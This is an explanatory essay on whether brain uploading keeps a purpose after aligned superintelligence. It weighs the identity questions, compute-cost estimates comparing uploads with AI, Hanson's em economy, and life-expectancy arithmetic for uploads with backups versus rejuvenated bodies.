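# Whether human uploading keeps a purpose after aligned superintelligence arrives

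## What uploading is, and how its purpose changed once AI came first

Uploading is the hypothetical copying of a particular person's brain into a computer, in enough detail that the resulting model thinks and acts as that person would. The model is called an upload or, in most of the technical literature, a "whole brain emulation". No one has yet uploaded a human, or even a mouse.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished emulation from simulation. An emulation reproduces a system's outward results, as a simulation does, but also the internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail. On their account, building one requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change from moment to moment, but fairly little understanding of how a whole brain thinks.

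Scanning produces the database by reading out which neurons connect to which, through what synapses, and how strongly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026), a long memo on the forum LessWrong, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At about 100 bits per synapse, the wiring comes to roughly two petabytes, which is a manageable amount of data. But synapses show up only at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and the instruments that work on living brains fall far short. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, while two-photon microscopy resolves one micrometre but reaches only a millimetre deep. The proposals nearest to practice therefore all use destructive scanning, which destroys the brain in the course of reading it. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes the usual version,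 in which the brain is frozen or vitrified, cut into thin slices and imaged by an array of microscopes, and image-recognition software then traces the connections. Brain preservation, which means fixing a brain with chemicals, cold or both after legal death in the hope of later revival, would let the slicing wait until the rest of the technology is ready.

A brain scan will not run without the rules by which neurons compute and change, and finding those rules is called functionalization. Biophysicists know the rules well for changes over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses strengthen, weaken and disappear over hours and weeks, the changes that underlie learning and memory. djbinder estimates that an upload with good fast rules but no slow ones might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. It could not form new memories. If the slow rules were slightly wrong, the upload might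 resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognizable but with a different personality and way of learning.

Arguments about uploading often depend on whether the upload is faithful or enhanced. A faithful upload reproduces the person's abilities and character without improving them. An enhanced upload has more speed, memory or intelligence than the original. The case for trusting uploads relies mostly on faithfulness, since people trust a character they already know, while the case for their power relies mostly on enhancement. Enhancing a faithful upload risks value drift, a gradual shift in an agent's aims away from what its makers intended or what it would itself have endorsed. A biological human is a person still running on a living brain, with or without technological help.

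### Uploads as a route to safe AI

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted uploads for neuroscience, for the economic effects of copyable brains, for back-up copies of people, and as a test of ideas in the philosophy of mind. They did not list safety as a reason. They also compared uploading with artificial intelligence in a way that later became important. They wrote that uploading had a well-defined goal that engineers could apparently approach by extrapolating existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear way to measure how far off artificial intelligence was. They thought human uploads should be possible before mid-century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour turned out to be detailed enough, though they mentioned that AI might overtake uploading.

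The safety argument is that the makers of de novo AI, meaning AI designed and trained from scratch, must somehow give it human values, while an upload of a decent person would already have them. Bostrom weighed this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists three supposed advantages of getting uploads first: people better understand how such minds perform, uploads inherit human values, and progress to superintelligence might be slower. Bostrom doubted all three. Familiarity with ordinary humans is a poor guide to modified ones. An upload accurate enough to be useful might still lack the fine detail that values require, and humans are often not very nice to begin with. Slower progress also makes it more likely that several rival powers will share the outcome, which he thought bad. Someone would also later build the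 stronger de novo AI anyway, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, made the fullest case for developing uploads first despite this. Eth accepted that there would be a second transition but argued that uploads were the right people to manage it. Unusually able and ethical people, uploaded and run much faster than biological brains, would have more time to work on alignment. They could also supply more human feedback for training an AI, and psychiatry already has some ways to identify which of them are dangerous. If such a team could not build de novo AI safely, biological humans would be unlikely to do better. Eth acknowledged that the argument depends on who gets uploaded. In a competitive market for upload labour, firms would copy the most profitable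 workers and give less weight to ethics.

Another objection applies no matter how good the finished uploads would be. Uploading research yields knowledge about how brains compute long before it yields a person. Bostrom expected the research to contribute to brain-inspired AI first, then produce crude uploads, distorted and only roughly human, and later accurate ones. He considered brain-inspired AI one of the less desirable routes because people could build it without understanding it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research is harmful when anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems are solved, and a research programme that makes any progress will most likely spend its time in that range.

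Leading AI researchers did not expect much from emulation. Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups about which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) picked emulation, compared with 0% among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

### De novo AI came first

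As of December 2026, AI has arrived before uploading. *Lena, or the road not taken* (Belkin, 2026) compares stories in which uploads supply cheap mental labour with what happened. No upload technology exists, while AI systems write reports and software, translate text, and operate machines, and they match or beat the uploads of fiction at many of these tasks. AI is not yet superintelligent in every domain, and nobody can yet guarantee that a superintelligence would be aligned. But every system on the path to superintelligence is de novo, meaning that it is built from scratch rather than copied from a human brain.

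Brain mapping has been slow laboratory work. Hundreds of scientists took six years to map the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, researchers expect the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15. In an estimate that djbinder quotes and broadly accepts, Max Schons puts the first human brain emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could come 20 to 50 years later. On djbinder's reading, this emulation would probably be of a generic human brain with its learning switched off, and so not an upload of any particular person.

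The Foresight Institute made one late attempt to reopen the race with its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, which brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to ask whether a concerted push could produce uploads soon enough to help with AI safety. The organizers made the strategy conditional on AGI not arriving very soon. One speaker, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost under $100 million. The estimate in djbinder's memo is one to two billion dollars for the microscope components alone. Three and a half years after the workshop, nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse brain, so McIntyre's date looks very hard to meet.

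Powerful AI would help enormously with tracing neurons in images and designing experiments, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* makes a good case that some waiting would remain. If AGI arrived tomorrow, functionalization would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature. Testing the whole method on a mouse would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. The stages mostly have to run one after another, so djbinder estimates about six months if everything works the first time, and thinks more than a year is likelier. These are one person's rough figures, but the reason for expecting a delay seems more solid, since better planning does not make cells grow or tissue take up stain any faster. Eth would expect uploading to be harder. On that view, brain slices and neurons grown in dishes cannot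 reveal enough about the chemistry inside working synapses, and uploading will probably require nanoscale probes in living brains, which do not exist.

Uploads, then, will very likely arrive after the AI they were supposed to make safe. djbinder allows one exception, a global moratorium on further AI development that lasts long enough for uploads to mature. In the memo, djbinder guesses that the chance of such a moratorium, in a world where uploads also turn out to be useful for safety, is about 1%. These claims concern only the transition, and djbinder explicitly leaves aside whether uploads might have some role in the longer run.

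### What would count as a surviving purpose

An aligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human that reliably acts on the wishes and interests of the people it serves. If one arrives, uploading keeps a purpose only if it offers some good that the superintelligence cannot give to people who stay biological.

This test should compare an upload with a biological human who has a superintelligence as a doctor, teacher and assistant, and who can use whatever else it invents. That person has several alternatives to uploading, so comparing an upload with someone living in 2026, who forgets things, gets ill and dies, would unfairly favor the upload.

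The simplest alternative to uploading is AI assistance, in which the machine does a task or explains something without changing anyone's brain. Biological enhancement changes the brain or body by genetic or other medical means. Bostrom once thought that raising human intelligence this way, together with better institutions, was perhaps the most attractive route to machine superintelligence, because more competent people would oversee the transition. He added that even a greatly enhanced biological cortex could not come near the limits of machine hardware, so some levels of ability may be reachable only by uploads. Brain-computer interfaces fall between AI assistance and biological enhancement, connecting a living brain to a computer. Eth discusses a scheme in which the human acts as the limbic system, roughly the part that wants things, for an AI that carries out the wishes, but the pair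 could go no faster than the human.

The remaining alternative is a behavioural model, which an AI builds from records and conversation, rather than a brain scan, to predict how a person would behave. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that a model might one day imitate a person's memories, personality and behaviour closely enough to serve as a "digital descendant". The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes imitating behaviour, as such a model does, from replicating the architecture underneath, as an upload does. The architecture may not matter for some purposes. If a family wants to know what a grandmother would have advised, a good behavioural model might be enough, and no brain has to be destroyed to make it. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also thinks it possible that a superintelligence could work backwards from video,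 writings, medical data and brain images to something close to a working duplicate of the brain itself. The result would be an upload, so the distinction between behavioural models and uploads could blur.

Some purposes for uploading pass the test more easily than others. Many of the old reasons treated uploading as a means to something else, such as safe AI, cheap labour or a longer life. An aligned superintelligence weakens these reasons because it can often achieve the same ends another way. Bostrom calls the extreme case deep redundancy, a state in which human effort is unneeded for any practical end, including leisure and self-care. Nobody would then need an upload's labour, but somebody might still want to live as an upload for its own sake, much as people walk up mountains that have a cable car. That purpose still fails the test if a well-assisted biological human could have the same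 thing.

### Whether the upload is the same person

Some purposes also depend on the old philosophical question of what makes a later person the same one as an earlier person. Chalmers gives two arguments that support opposite conclusions about whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Both assume that the upload would be conscious, which is a separate dispute.

If a scanner copies Dave into a computer without harming his brain, there are then two of them, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave keeps the friends and possessions, and it is natural to say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. If the same procedure destroyed the brain, DigiDave would be no different. It is hard to see how the original's death could turn him into Dave if he was not Dave while the original lived, so destructive uploading looks like dying and leaving a digital twin behind.

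One possible answer is the closest-continuer theory, which says that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Dave then survives as BioDave when both exist, and as DigiDave when only DigiDave does. Many people find this unacceptable because it makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to a different body. Chalmers prefers a reply from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which treats the case as fission, as if Dave had split in two. Dave survives as both, though he is strictly identical to neither, and survival is what he had reason to care about. This still leaves some practical difficulties, such as deciding who gets the house.

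In the opposing argument, a surgeon replaces Dave's brain slowly, swapping 1% of it each month for a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. If Dave*ₙ* is the person after *n* months, and each Dave*ₙ₊₁* is the same person as Dave*ₙ*, then Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to identify the month in which he died or, if the replacements are small enough, the single neuron whose loss killed him. The same process could also be sped up to take hours, then seconds. At the limit it becomes instant destructive uploading, and no particular speed looks like the one at which Dave stops surviving.

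A doubter can say that survival comes in degrees, so Dave fades away over the hundred months. Chalmers thinks a better answer is that the intermediate stages help preserve identity. A ship whose owner replaces the planks one at a time is arguably still the same ship, unlike a replica built from new timber. He is not sure how far this comparison applies to people.

He instinctively leans towards the optimistic view, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, and quite sure that it is the safest form of uploading. This is awkward for anyone hoping to upload, because gradual replacement, as people usually imagine it, needs tiny machines that take over neurons one by one in a living brain, while the method closer to being feasible is destructive slicing.

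How much personal identity matters depends on what the upload is for. Sandberg and Bostrom list separate criteria for success. An upload might do a person's job, and even pass for that person among people who knew them, without anyone settling who it is. Continuing the original person is a further criterion, which they explain as the original having good reason to care about the upload's future as their own. An upload can do useful work without meeting that criterion. If a copy of a great surgeon operates as well as the surgeon did, the patient has no reason to care whether it is the same person. But someone who uploads to survive needs the upload to be a continuation of them. If pessimists are right that it isn't, a person who undergoes destructive scanning to escape death dies, and the upload is someone else with their memories. A superintelligence could make the scan more accurate, but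 that would not help, because the pessimists' objection applies even to a perfect copy.

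## Cost estimates: could uploaded people do useful work beside AI?

An upload that works for a living has to earn more than the cost of the chips it runs on. The most detailed public estimate of that cost is djbinder's LessWrong memo from April 2026. On the Effective Altruism Forum, djbinder reports a background in physics and a job on the biosecurity team at the funder Open Philanthropy, so this is a careful outsider's estimate. Anthropic's model Claude helped with the calculations and wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed chip counts. The figures could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but this matters less because the gap they show between uploads and AI is far wider.

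### From synapses to chips

The cost estimates start from a brain model in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The model represents each neuron as five connected compartments that follow the standard equations for electrical signals in nerve cells, and each synapse can briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The computer updates the whole brain every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, or 10,000 times per simulated second.

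Each of the 86 billion neurons takes about 3.5 million arithmetic operations per second, which comes to 3 × 10¹⁷ in total. A synapse is much simpler, at 8 operations per step or 80,000 per second, but there are 170 trillion of them:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 × 10⁴ operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Synapses therefore account for 98% of the work. AI computing power is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The H100's fastest circuits multiply dense grids of numbers, as AI models require, but a brain simulation can't use them because the brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. On this kind of work, an H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 chips.

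Moving the data would be harder still. If each synapse needs 16 bytes and the machine reads all of them 10,000 times per second, it has to move 27 exabytes every second. That raises the number of chips needed to between 400,000 and a million.

Nearly all of this computation would be wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times per second. More than 99.9% of the synapse updates would happen when no spike had arrived. A better program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using an exact formula to calculate how far the synapse has decayed since the last one. That takes about 100 operations per spike instead of 80,000 per second. djbinder expects the whole simulation to speed up by only 10 to 50 times, because the neurons' own equations still have to run at every step and these chips are bad at fetching scattered data.

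The original model also leaves out long-term learning, which a working upload would need. Adding it roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the data stored for each synapse. Using less precise numbers offsets some of this increase.

After all these adjustments, the central case needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 5,000 chips could supply that, but they wouldn't have enough memory to hold the brain. A synapse that stays silent for a second needs almost no arithmetic, but its strength and recent history must stay in fast memory because a spike could arrive at any moment. With learning included, the synapses fill about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing them takes about 44,000 chips, which djbinder rounds to 40,000. The machine has to be this large mainly to store the brain, and much of its arithmetic capacity would go unused at ordinary human speed.

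The lower figures in djbinder's range come from deleting the weakest synapses, on the theory that they contribute little.

| Case | Synapses deleted | Memory | H100-equivalent chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still behaves properly after this kind of pruning, let alone that a person's character survives it. The pessimistic row is therefore the best supported of the three, though djbinder treats $40,000 as the central estimate.

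### What an hour of thought would cost

In the central case, running an upload at human speed takes 20,000 H100s. Renting one H100 costs about $2 an hour, so an hour of the upload's thinking costs about $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, which makes the upload about 200 times as expensive.

Running the upload faster improves the ratio, up to a point. All the chips must finish one step before any can start the next, and at *N* times human speed each step can last only 100/*N* microseconds. In the central case, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons and takes 11 microseconds to compute a step. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for passing spikes around the machine. At ten times, it lasts ten microseconds, which is too short even for the computation. djbinder therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed, where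 an hour of thought costs $8,000, or 40 times the professional's rate.

A richer employer could raise this limit by using more chips. Twice as many chips would each hold half as many neurons and could finish a step in about half the time. The bill for each hour of real time would also double, so the price of an hour of thought would hardly change. At a hundred times human speed, however, each step would have to finish in a microsecond, about as long as a message takes to make a round trip across the network, so adding chips would no longer help.

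Existing simulations fall far short of this. In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, at about 1/120th of real-time speed. djbinder's machine would use about 20,000 chips, model each neuron in more detail, and run 600 times as fast. At $2 per chip-hour, simulating an hour of thought on the 2024 system would have cost about $3.4 million. Better software could close much of the gap between the two systems, but the published tests of the spike-by-spike method cover only networks on single chips, and nobody knows how much efficiency it would lose across 20,000. The $8,000 figure could well be too low.

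It also leaves out the price of making the upload. djbinder estimates that scanning one brain would cost around $4 billion with current equipment. djbinder also uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, and 1% of those could run 20 copies of the scanned person. If the copies all ran at five times human speed for a year and, generously, never slept, they would produce 876,000 hours of thought. The scan would add more than $4,500 to the cost of each hour, though it would add less if the copies worked for decades.

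An upload would compete mainly with AI, which costs much less than a senior professional. A 2,000-word report takes about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, that costs less than ten cents. An upload might need several hours to write the same report, at $40,000 an hour. The AI figure is somewhat low, since a model given a hard job will think and redraft at length before it produces the final text. But even a thousand times as many tokens would cost only about $90 at the higher price.

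The 20,000 chips needed to run one uploaded person could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips. Larger future models might need a hundred chips each, which would reduce the number of copies to 200.

### How far the price could fall

Estimates based on today's chips go out of date. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that technology trends would continue when they gave their mid-century date, and people who expect uploading often appeal to Moore's law, the long trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. If the price of running an upload halved at that pace, a 200-fold fall would take between seven and eight halvings, or about 15 years. A 40-fold fall from the $8,000 figure would take about 11 years. If the price of fast memory, the main expense here, halved only every three years, the 200-fold fall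 would take 23 years.

These waits are short, so the $40,000 figure is not a good reason to think uploads will always be too expensive.

Distillation, which in AI means training a small network to reproduce what a large one does, could save money sooner. The same could be tried with an upload in place of the large network. If the brain divides neatly into regions whose incoming and outgoing spikes a computer can record, each region supplies a huge amount of training data, and distillation may be fairly cheap. A small network trained only on the upload's words and actions would get far less information for every hour the upload runs.

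Distillation could make an upload much cheaper to run. In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the computing needed to match the brain's mental work, about 600 times less than djbinder's central case. A single H100 can do roughly that many on the dense arithmetic that suits it. If a distilled upload reached Carlsmith's figure and also fitted into one chip's memory, it would cost $2 an hour, less than skilled professionals charge.

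A distilled network might not be the same person as the upload. djbinder guesses that it could reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour at moderate cost, but is much less confident that it could capture how their beliefs, memories and habits would develop over months. Teaching the network how these change might require running the full upload through long stretches of life. At $8,000 per simulated hour, one simulated year costs $70 million and takes about ten weeks, and training might need many such years under different circumstances. If uploads are conscious, someone would have to live through those years, which is a serious moral problem. A network trained only on what the upload says and does is also much closer to a behavioural model than to an emulation, so it may have lost whatever made scanning the brain worthwhile.

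A superintelligence would probably find savings that nobody has thought of. djbinder doubts that it could find a fundamentally better way to scan, because getting petabytes of detail out of a brain runs into physical limits. Running costs seem to have much more room to fall. An H100 is poorly suited to imitating neurons, and a chip that kept each synapse's memory next to the circuits that use it would avoid much of the waste. The brain shows that much lower running costs are physically possible, since it runs the same synapses on about 20 watts, or around a fifth of a cent of electricity per hour. Engineers may not be able to match this, but a price based on rented 2026 hardware is a poor guide to what uploads would cost after decades of superintelligent engineering.

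### Why cheaper uploads would still lose to AI

Cheaper uploads would have better job prospects only if AI did not become cheaper at the same rate, and most of these savings would apply to both. If chips become 200 times cheaper, the cost of running an upload falls from $40,000 to $200 an hour, but the same money then rents 200 times as much AI. Matching a human professional's wage of $200 an hour would not be enough, because an employer has no reason to pay that much once AI can do the same work.

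Some improvements would favour uploads in particular, such as chips designed for spikes and sparse wiring. These could narrow the gap with AI but could hardly reverse it, because AI designers can copy whatever is useful in brains and leave out the rest, which a faithful upload has to keep. Brains evolved under the limits of slow chemistry, skull size and food supply, and much of what they do has little to do with abstract thought. Checking a contract doesn't require the parts that regulate hunger or store memories of a childhood street, but those may be exactly the parts the uploaded person cares about. Removing them would save money by making the upload less of a person and more like de novo AI.

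The principle of comparative advantage gives biological humans some hope of paid work alongside AI, but it gives uploads much less. Under this principle, a person who is worse at everything can still trade profitably by doing whatever they are least bad at, because the more able party's time is better spent elsewhere. A biological worker's brain already exists and uses no chips, whereas each hour of an upload's time takes chips that could be running AI. To be worth hiring, an upload has to produce more than the hundreds or thousands of AIs it displaces.

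The remaining jobs are those where the customer wants a human, or one human in particular. People may always prefer a human priest, or want to hear a song from the singer who wrote it. For most such jobs, a living person is available at a tiny fraction of the price, without the destruction of a brain that uploading requires. Uploads would face no competition from living people only when the person wanted is dead, or when more people want that person's company than one body can serve. djbinder also considers some non-commercial jobs, but doubts that uploads would make more trustworthy overseers than well-tested AI or a better guide to human values than living people.

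### Hanson's economy of uploads

The economist Robin Hanson reached the opposite conclusion in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an upload), mainly by assuming uploads would arrive first. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said the technology for uploading would probably be ready within roughly a century. His age of em begins when ems become cheap enough to displace humans from almost all jobs.

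As long as an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody can make money by running another copy, and the extra workers push wages down until pay barely covers that cost. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would typically run about a thousand times faster than a biological brain. Many would finish a task within hours and then end or retire, while the others could work for perhaps a century of subjective time before retiring to a slower speed. All biological humans would have to retire quickly, though collectively they would be rich. The era might last only a year or two of calendar time.

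Hanson's speeds are hard to reconcile with djbinder's machine. At a thousand times human speed, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so chips spread through a large building could not stay synchronized. Hanson was picturing much later hardware, which might be compact enough. But his ems need that hardware to run as he describes, and by the time anyone can build it, AI will be running on it too.

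Hanson considered the possibility that AI would overtake ems and dismissed it. He argued that, at past rates of progress, AI built by ordinary methods would need two to four centuries to reach human ability even in a typical subfield, so uploads could take a very long time and still arrive first. He accepted that an em economy would speed up AI research. If ems appeared halfway through a 300-year wait, the remaining progress would take ten doublings of the economy, and an economy that doubled every month would complete these in ten months. But ems would think so fast that those ten months would feel to them like at least a thousand years.

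Hanson's forecast about AI was badly wrong, but his economic argument does not depend on it. If anyone can copy a capable worker, competition will push the price of that work down towards the cost of the cheapest mind that can do it. Hanson expected that mind to be an em (an emulated human brain), but it will now be an AI, and an upload that costs more to run will not earn enough to pay for its own chips. The reasoning that led him to expect poor but busy ems therefore implies that nobody would employ them.

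He also told MIT IDE, however, that ems would take almost every human job because they are so similar to humans, whereas machines that are very different from people leave more room for each to do what it does best. Because de novo AI is different from people, it could leave a few kinds of work for humanlike minds, but biological humans have the same kind of mind and much lower running costs than ems.

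Hanson has since become less definite about which technology will lead. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a writer more worried about AI, he still thinks an AI-dominated economy is the most likely cause of the next great acceleration in growth, but says that AI would only "perhaps" take the form of brain emulations and might come "in more alien forms". He is still interested in emulations, and his 2026 talk for the Foresight Institute had the same title as the book.

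### Being an upload is not a job

djbinder's memo leaves aside the longer-term role of uploads and does not consider whether they would have moral status, so we cannot use its estimates to judge whether it would be good to be one. The estimates show that an employer should hire an AI instead of an upload, but that is no objection to someone who wants to live as an upload without working.

For that person, price determines how soon uploading becomes affordable and how many people can have it. At $40,000 an hour, a year of life at ordinary speed costs about $350 million. Uploading eight billion people would take 160 trillion chips, roughly four million times the world's supply at the end of 2026. Mass uploading is out of reach for now, but improvements too small to make uploads competitive would still make them affordable. At the pace of Moore's law, the annual bill would fall to $35,000 in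 about 27 years. A society made rich by superintelligence might pay for uploading much sooner.

An upload could also run at a hundredth of human speed. It would need just as much memory, but the chips would have a hundred times as long to fetch the data for each synapse, so it could use slower, cheaper storage. A retired upload might not mind living at that speed, but it would be far too slow for holding a job.

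## Mortality arithmetic: rejuvenated bodies compared with uploads

One reason to become an upload is to avoid dying. The biological alternative is rejuvenation, medicine that makes an ageing body youthful and keeps it that way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that a superintelligence could develop such medicine, and estimates how long people would then live.

Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of 0.05% to 0.08% a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom takes a figure of 0.07% and holds it constant for life. When the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that risk:

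1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

If a town keeps its population at 10,000 by admitting a newcomer whenever somebody dies, and seven people die there each year, it would take about 1,400 years to reach 10,000 deaths. That is also how long the average resident would survive. Lifespans would vary widely. About 7% of people would die within the first century and half within about 990 years, while 3% would still be alive after 5,000.

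Bostrom considers the figure conservative, partly because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. The figure leaves out what he calls more radical possibilities, such as uploading with periodic backups, which he thinks could make lives vastly longer, though he does not calculate by how much.

### What backups add

*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates the risk of death for an upload with backups. Suppose each of *N* copies has an independent chance *μ* of being destroyed in any year, and someone replaces each lost copy from a surviving one. The upload dies only if every copy is destroyed in the same year, which has probability *μᴺ*.

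If an upload has three copies, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of loss, the chance of losing all three in one year is 0.01³, or one in a million, so life expectancy is a million years. If there is also a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of something destroying all the copies together, such as a war or a fault in shared software, the total risk rises to 11 in a million and life expectancy falls to about 91,000 years.

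| Copies | Life expectancy, independent risks only | Life expectancy with the shared risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 2 | 10,000 years | 9,100 years |
| 3 | 1 million years | 91,000 years |
| 4 | 100 million years | 99,900 years |

With the shared risk included, a fourth copy raises life expectancy by only about a tenth, and no number of copies can raise it past 100,000 years.

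These risks are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. But the comparison with a rejuvenated body depends heavily on the shared risk. If it were one in 1,000 a year, an upload with perfect backups would live for 1,000 years on average, less than Bostrom's 1,400 for a rejuvenated body. Many shared dangers would also threaten people in rejuvenated bodies, though. If war had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, uploaded or not, the rejuvenated person's life expectancy would fall to about 590 years. The upload would then live longer on average, but less than twice as long.

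Any fixed number of copies will eventually all fail at the same time, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number needs to grow only logarithmically to give some chance of surviving forever. At a 1% yearly risk, three copies by year 1,000, six by year one million and nine by year one billion would be enough. They expect this result not to hold in practice because the copies would share risks. All the copies might orbit one unstable star, or a large collection might attract terrorists. The system that detects and replaces lost copies could also break down, although using several independent systems would reduce that risk.

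Ordinary data storage has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Keeping Bits Safe*, an article in Communications of the ACM, warns that the risk of losing data grows with both the amount of data and the time it has to last. An upload would be petabytes of data meant to last for millennia. Copies are also less independent than they seem if they run the same software or if one superintelligence maintains them all.

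*Survival Strategies* (2008) distinguishes two ways to last indefinitely, being many and being smart, and holds that a single individual must rely on being smart. Backups would let an uploaded person be many, while a rejuvenated human would have to be smart or have a superintelligence that foresees dangers.

### Where rejuvenation stands

Bostrom assumes youthful death rates without trying to show that medicine can achieve them. The most closely watched research on rejuvenation is on partial cellular reprogramming. In work that won a Nobel Prize in 2012, Shinya Yamanaka used four genes to return adult cells to an embryonic-like state. Doing that inside a body could cause tumours. Partial reprogramming stops earlier, in the hope that an old nerve cell will recover youthful patterns of gene activity while remaining a nerve cell.

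In 2020 David Sinclair's group at Harvard Medical School tried this in mice with three of the four genes, leaving out c-Myc because of its link to cancer. Treated mice had twice as many surviving nerve cells in the retina and five times as much nerve regrowth, according to *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), a report by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Vision improved in old mice and in mice with a form of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve.

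Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, developed the method into a treatment called ER-100. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it for a human trial in January 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, and Life Biosciences (2026) announced the first patient on 9 June. A doctor injects a virus carrying the three genes into one eye. For the next eight weeks, the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic that switches the genes on. Stopping the drug should switch them off. According to Veeva's record of the trial, doctors watch the first patient at each new dose for 28 days, and an independent board reviews the data before other patients receive that dose.

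The first three patients, all with glaucoma, received the lowest dose. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reported in October that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), a Chinese article based on the company's announcement, reported that by day 56 both of these patients had improved by more than four decibels at 28% or more of the points in a visual-field test. At those points they could detect a light about two and a half times dimmer than before.

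This is weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no control group, and people's scores on visual-field tests vary with attention and practice. The company did not release full maps of the patients' vision or their results on an eye chart. Day 56 is also when patients finish the doxycycline, so nobody yet knows whether the gains last without it. The next group will get three times the dose, and the investigators plan to follow patients for up to five years.

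In June, the Chinese science newspaper 中国科学报 reported mixed views among outside researchers in *全球首例！细胞“年轻化”疗法启动人体试验用重编程治疗青光眼* (2026). Matt Kaeberlein, co-founder of the health company Optispan, sees great potential but a large risk of serious side effects. He thinks the eye is a sensible place to start because a failure is unlikely to kill anyone. Pete Williams of the Centre for Eye Research Australia points out that even a successful treatment would not prove that the cells had really become younger. Life Biosciences says it is too early to work on rejuvenating the whole body. It has tested reprogramming in animals with liver disease, but its human results so far come from three eyes.

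AI developers promise much faster progress. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* describes the central idea of a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, have both invested in cellular reprogramming, according to a 2026 Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功*.

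A superintelligence could learn fairly quickly whether a treatment had cut the death rate of 80-year-olds to 0.07%, because about 70 of 100,000 treated people would then die in a year instead of thousands. But it would have to wait a thousand years to observe directly whether the rate stayed that low throughout. Rejuvenation is therefore unproven, though unlike uploading it has reached human patients.

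### Accidents and a thousand years of memory

Perfect rejuvenation would still leave a person with one brain, which a fall or a fire could destroy. A remote body could remove much of this danger. The brain would stay somewhere well guarded, inside its original body or outside it, while the person saw, felt and moved through a robot elsewhere. A radio signal can travel 3,000 kilometres and back in 20 milliseconds, a delay most people would barely notice. The round trip to the Moon takes more than two and a half seconds, so a remote body works much better for someone who stays on Earth. If using one cut the remaining risk tenfold, life expectancy would rise from 1,400 to 14,000 years.

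Memory is harder to assess because nobody has observed a brain much more than 120 years old. Raw capacity may be sufficient. A brain's synapses can hold roughly two petabytes, which is nearly 400,000 bits for every second of a 1,400-year life. Most of those synapses serve other functions, but 1% of them could still store about 4,000 bits for each second, or roughly eighty words of plain text.

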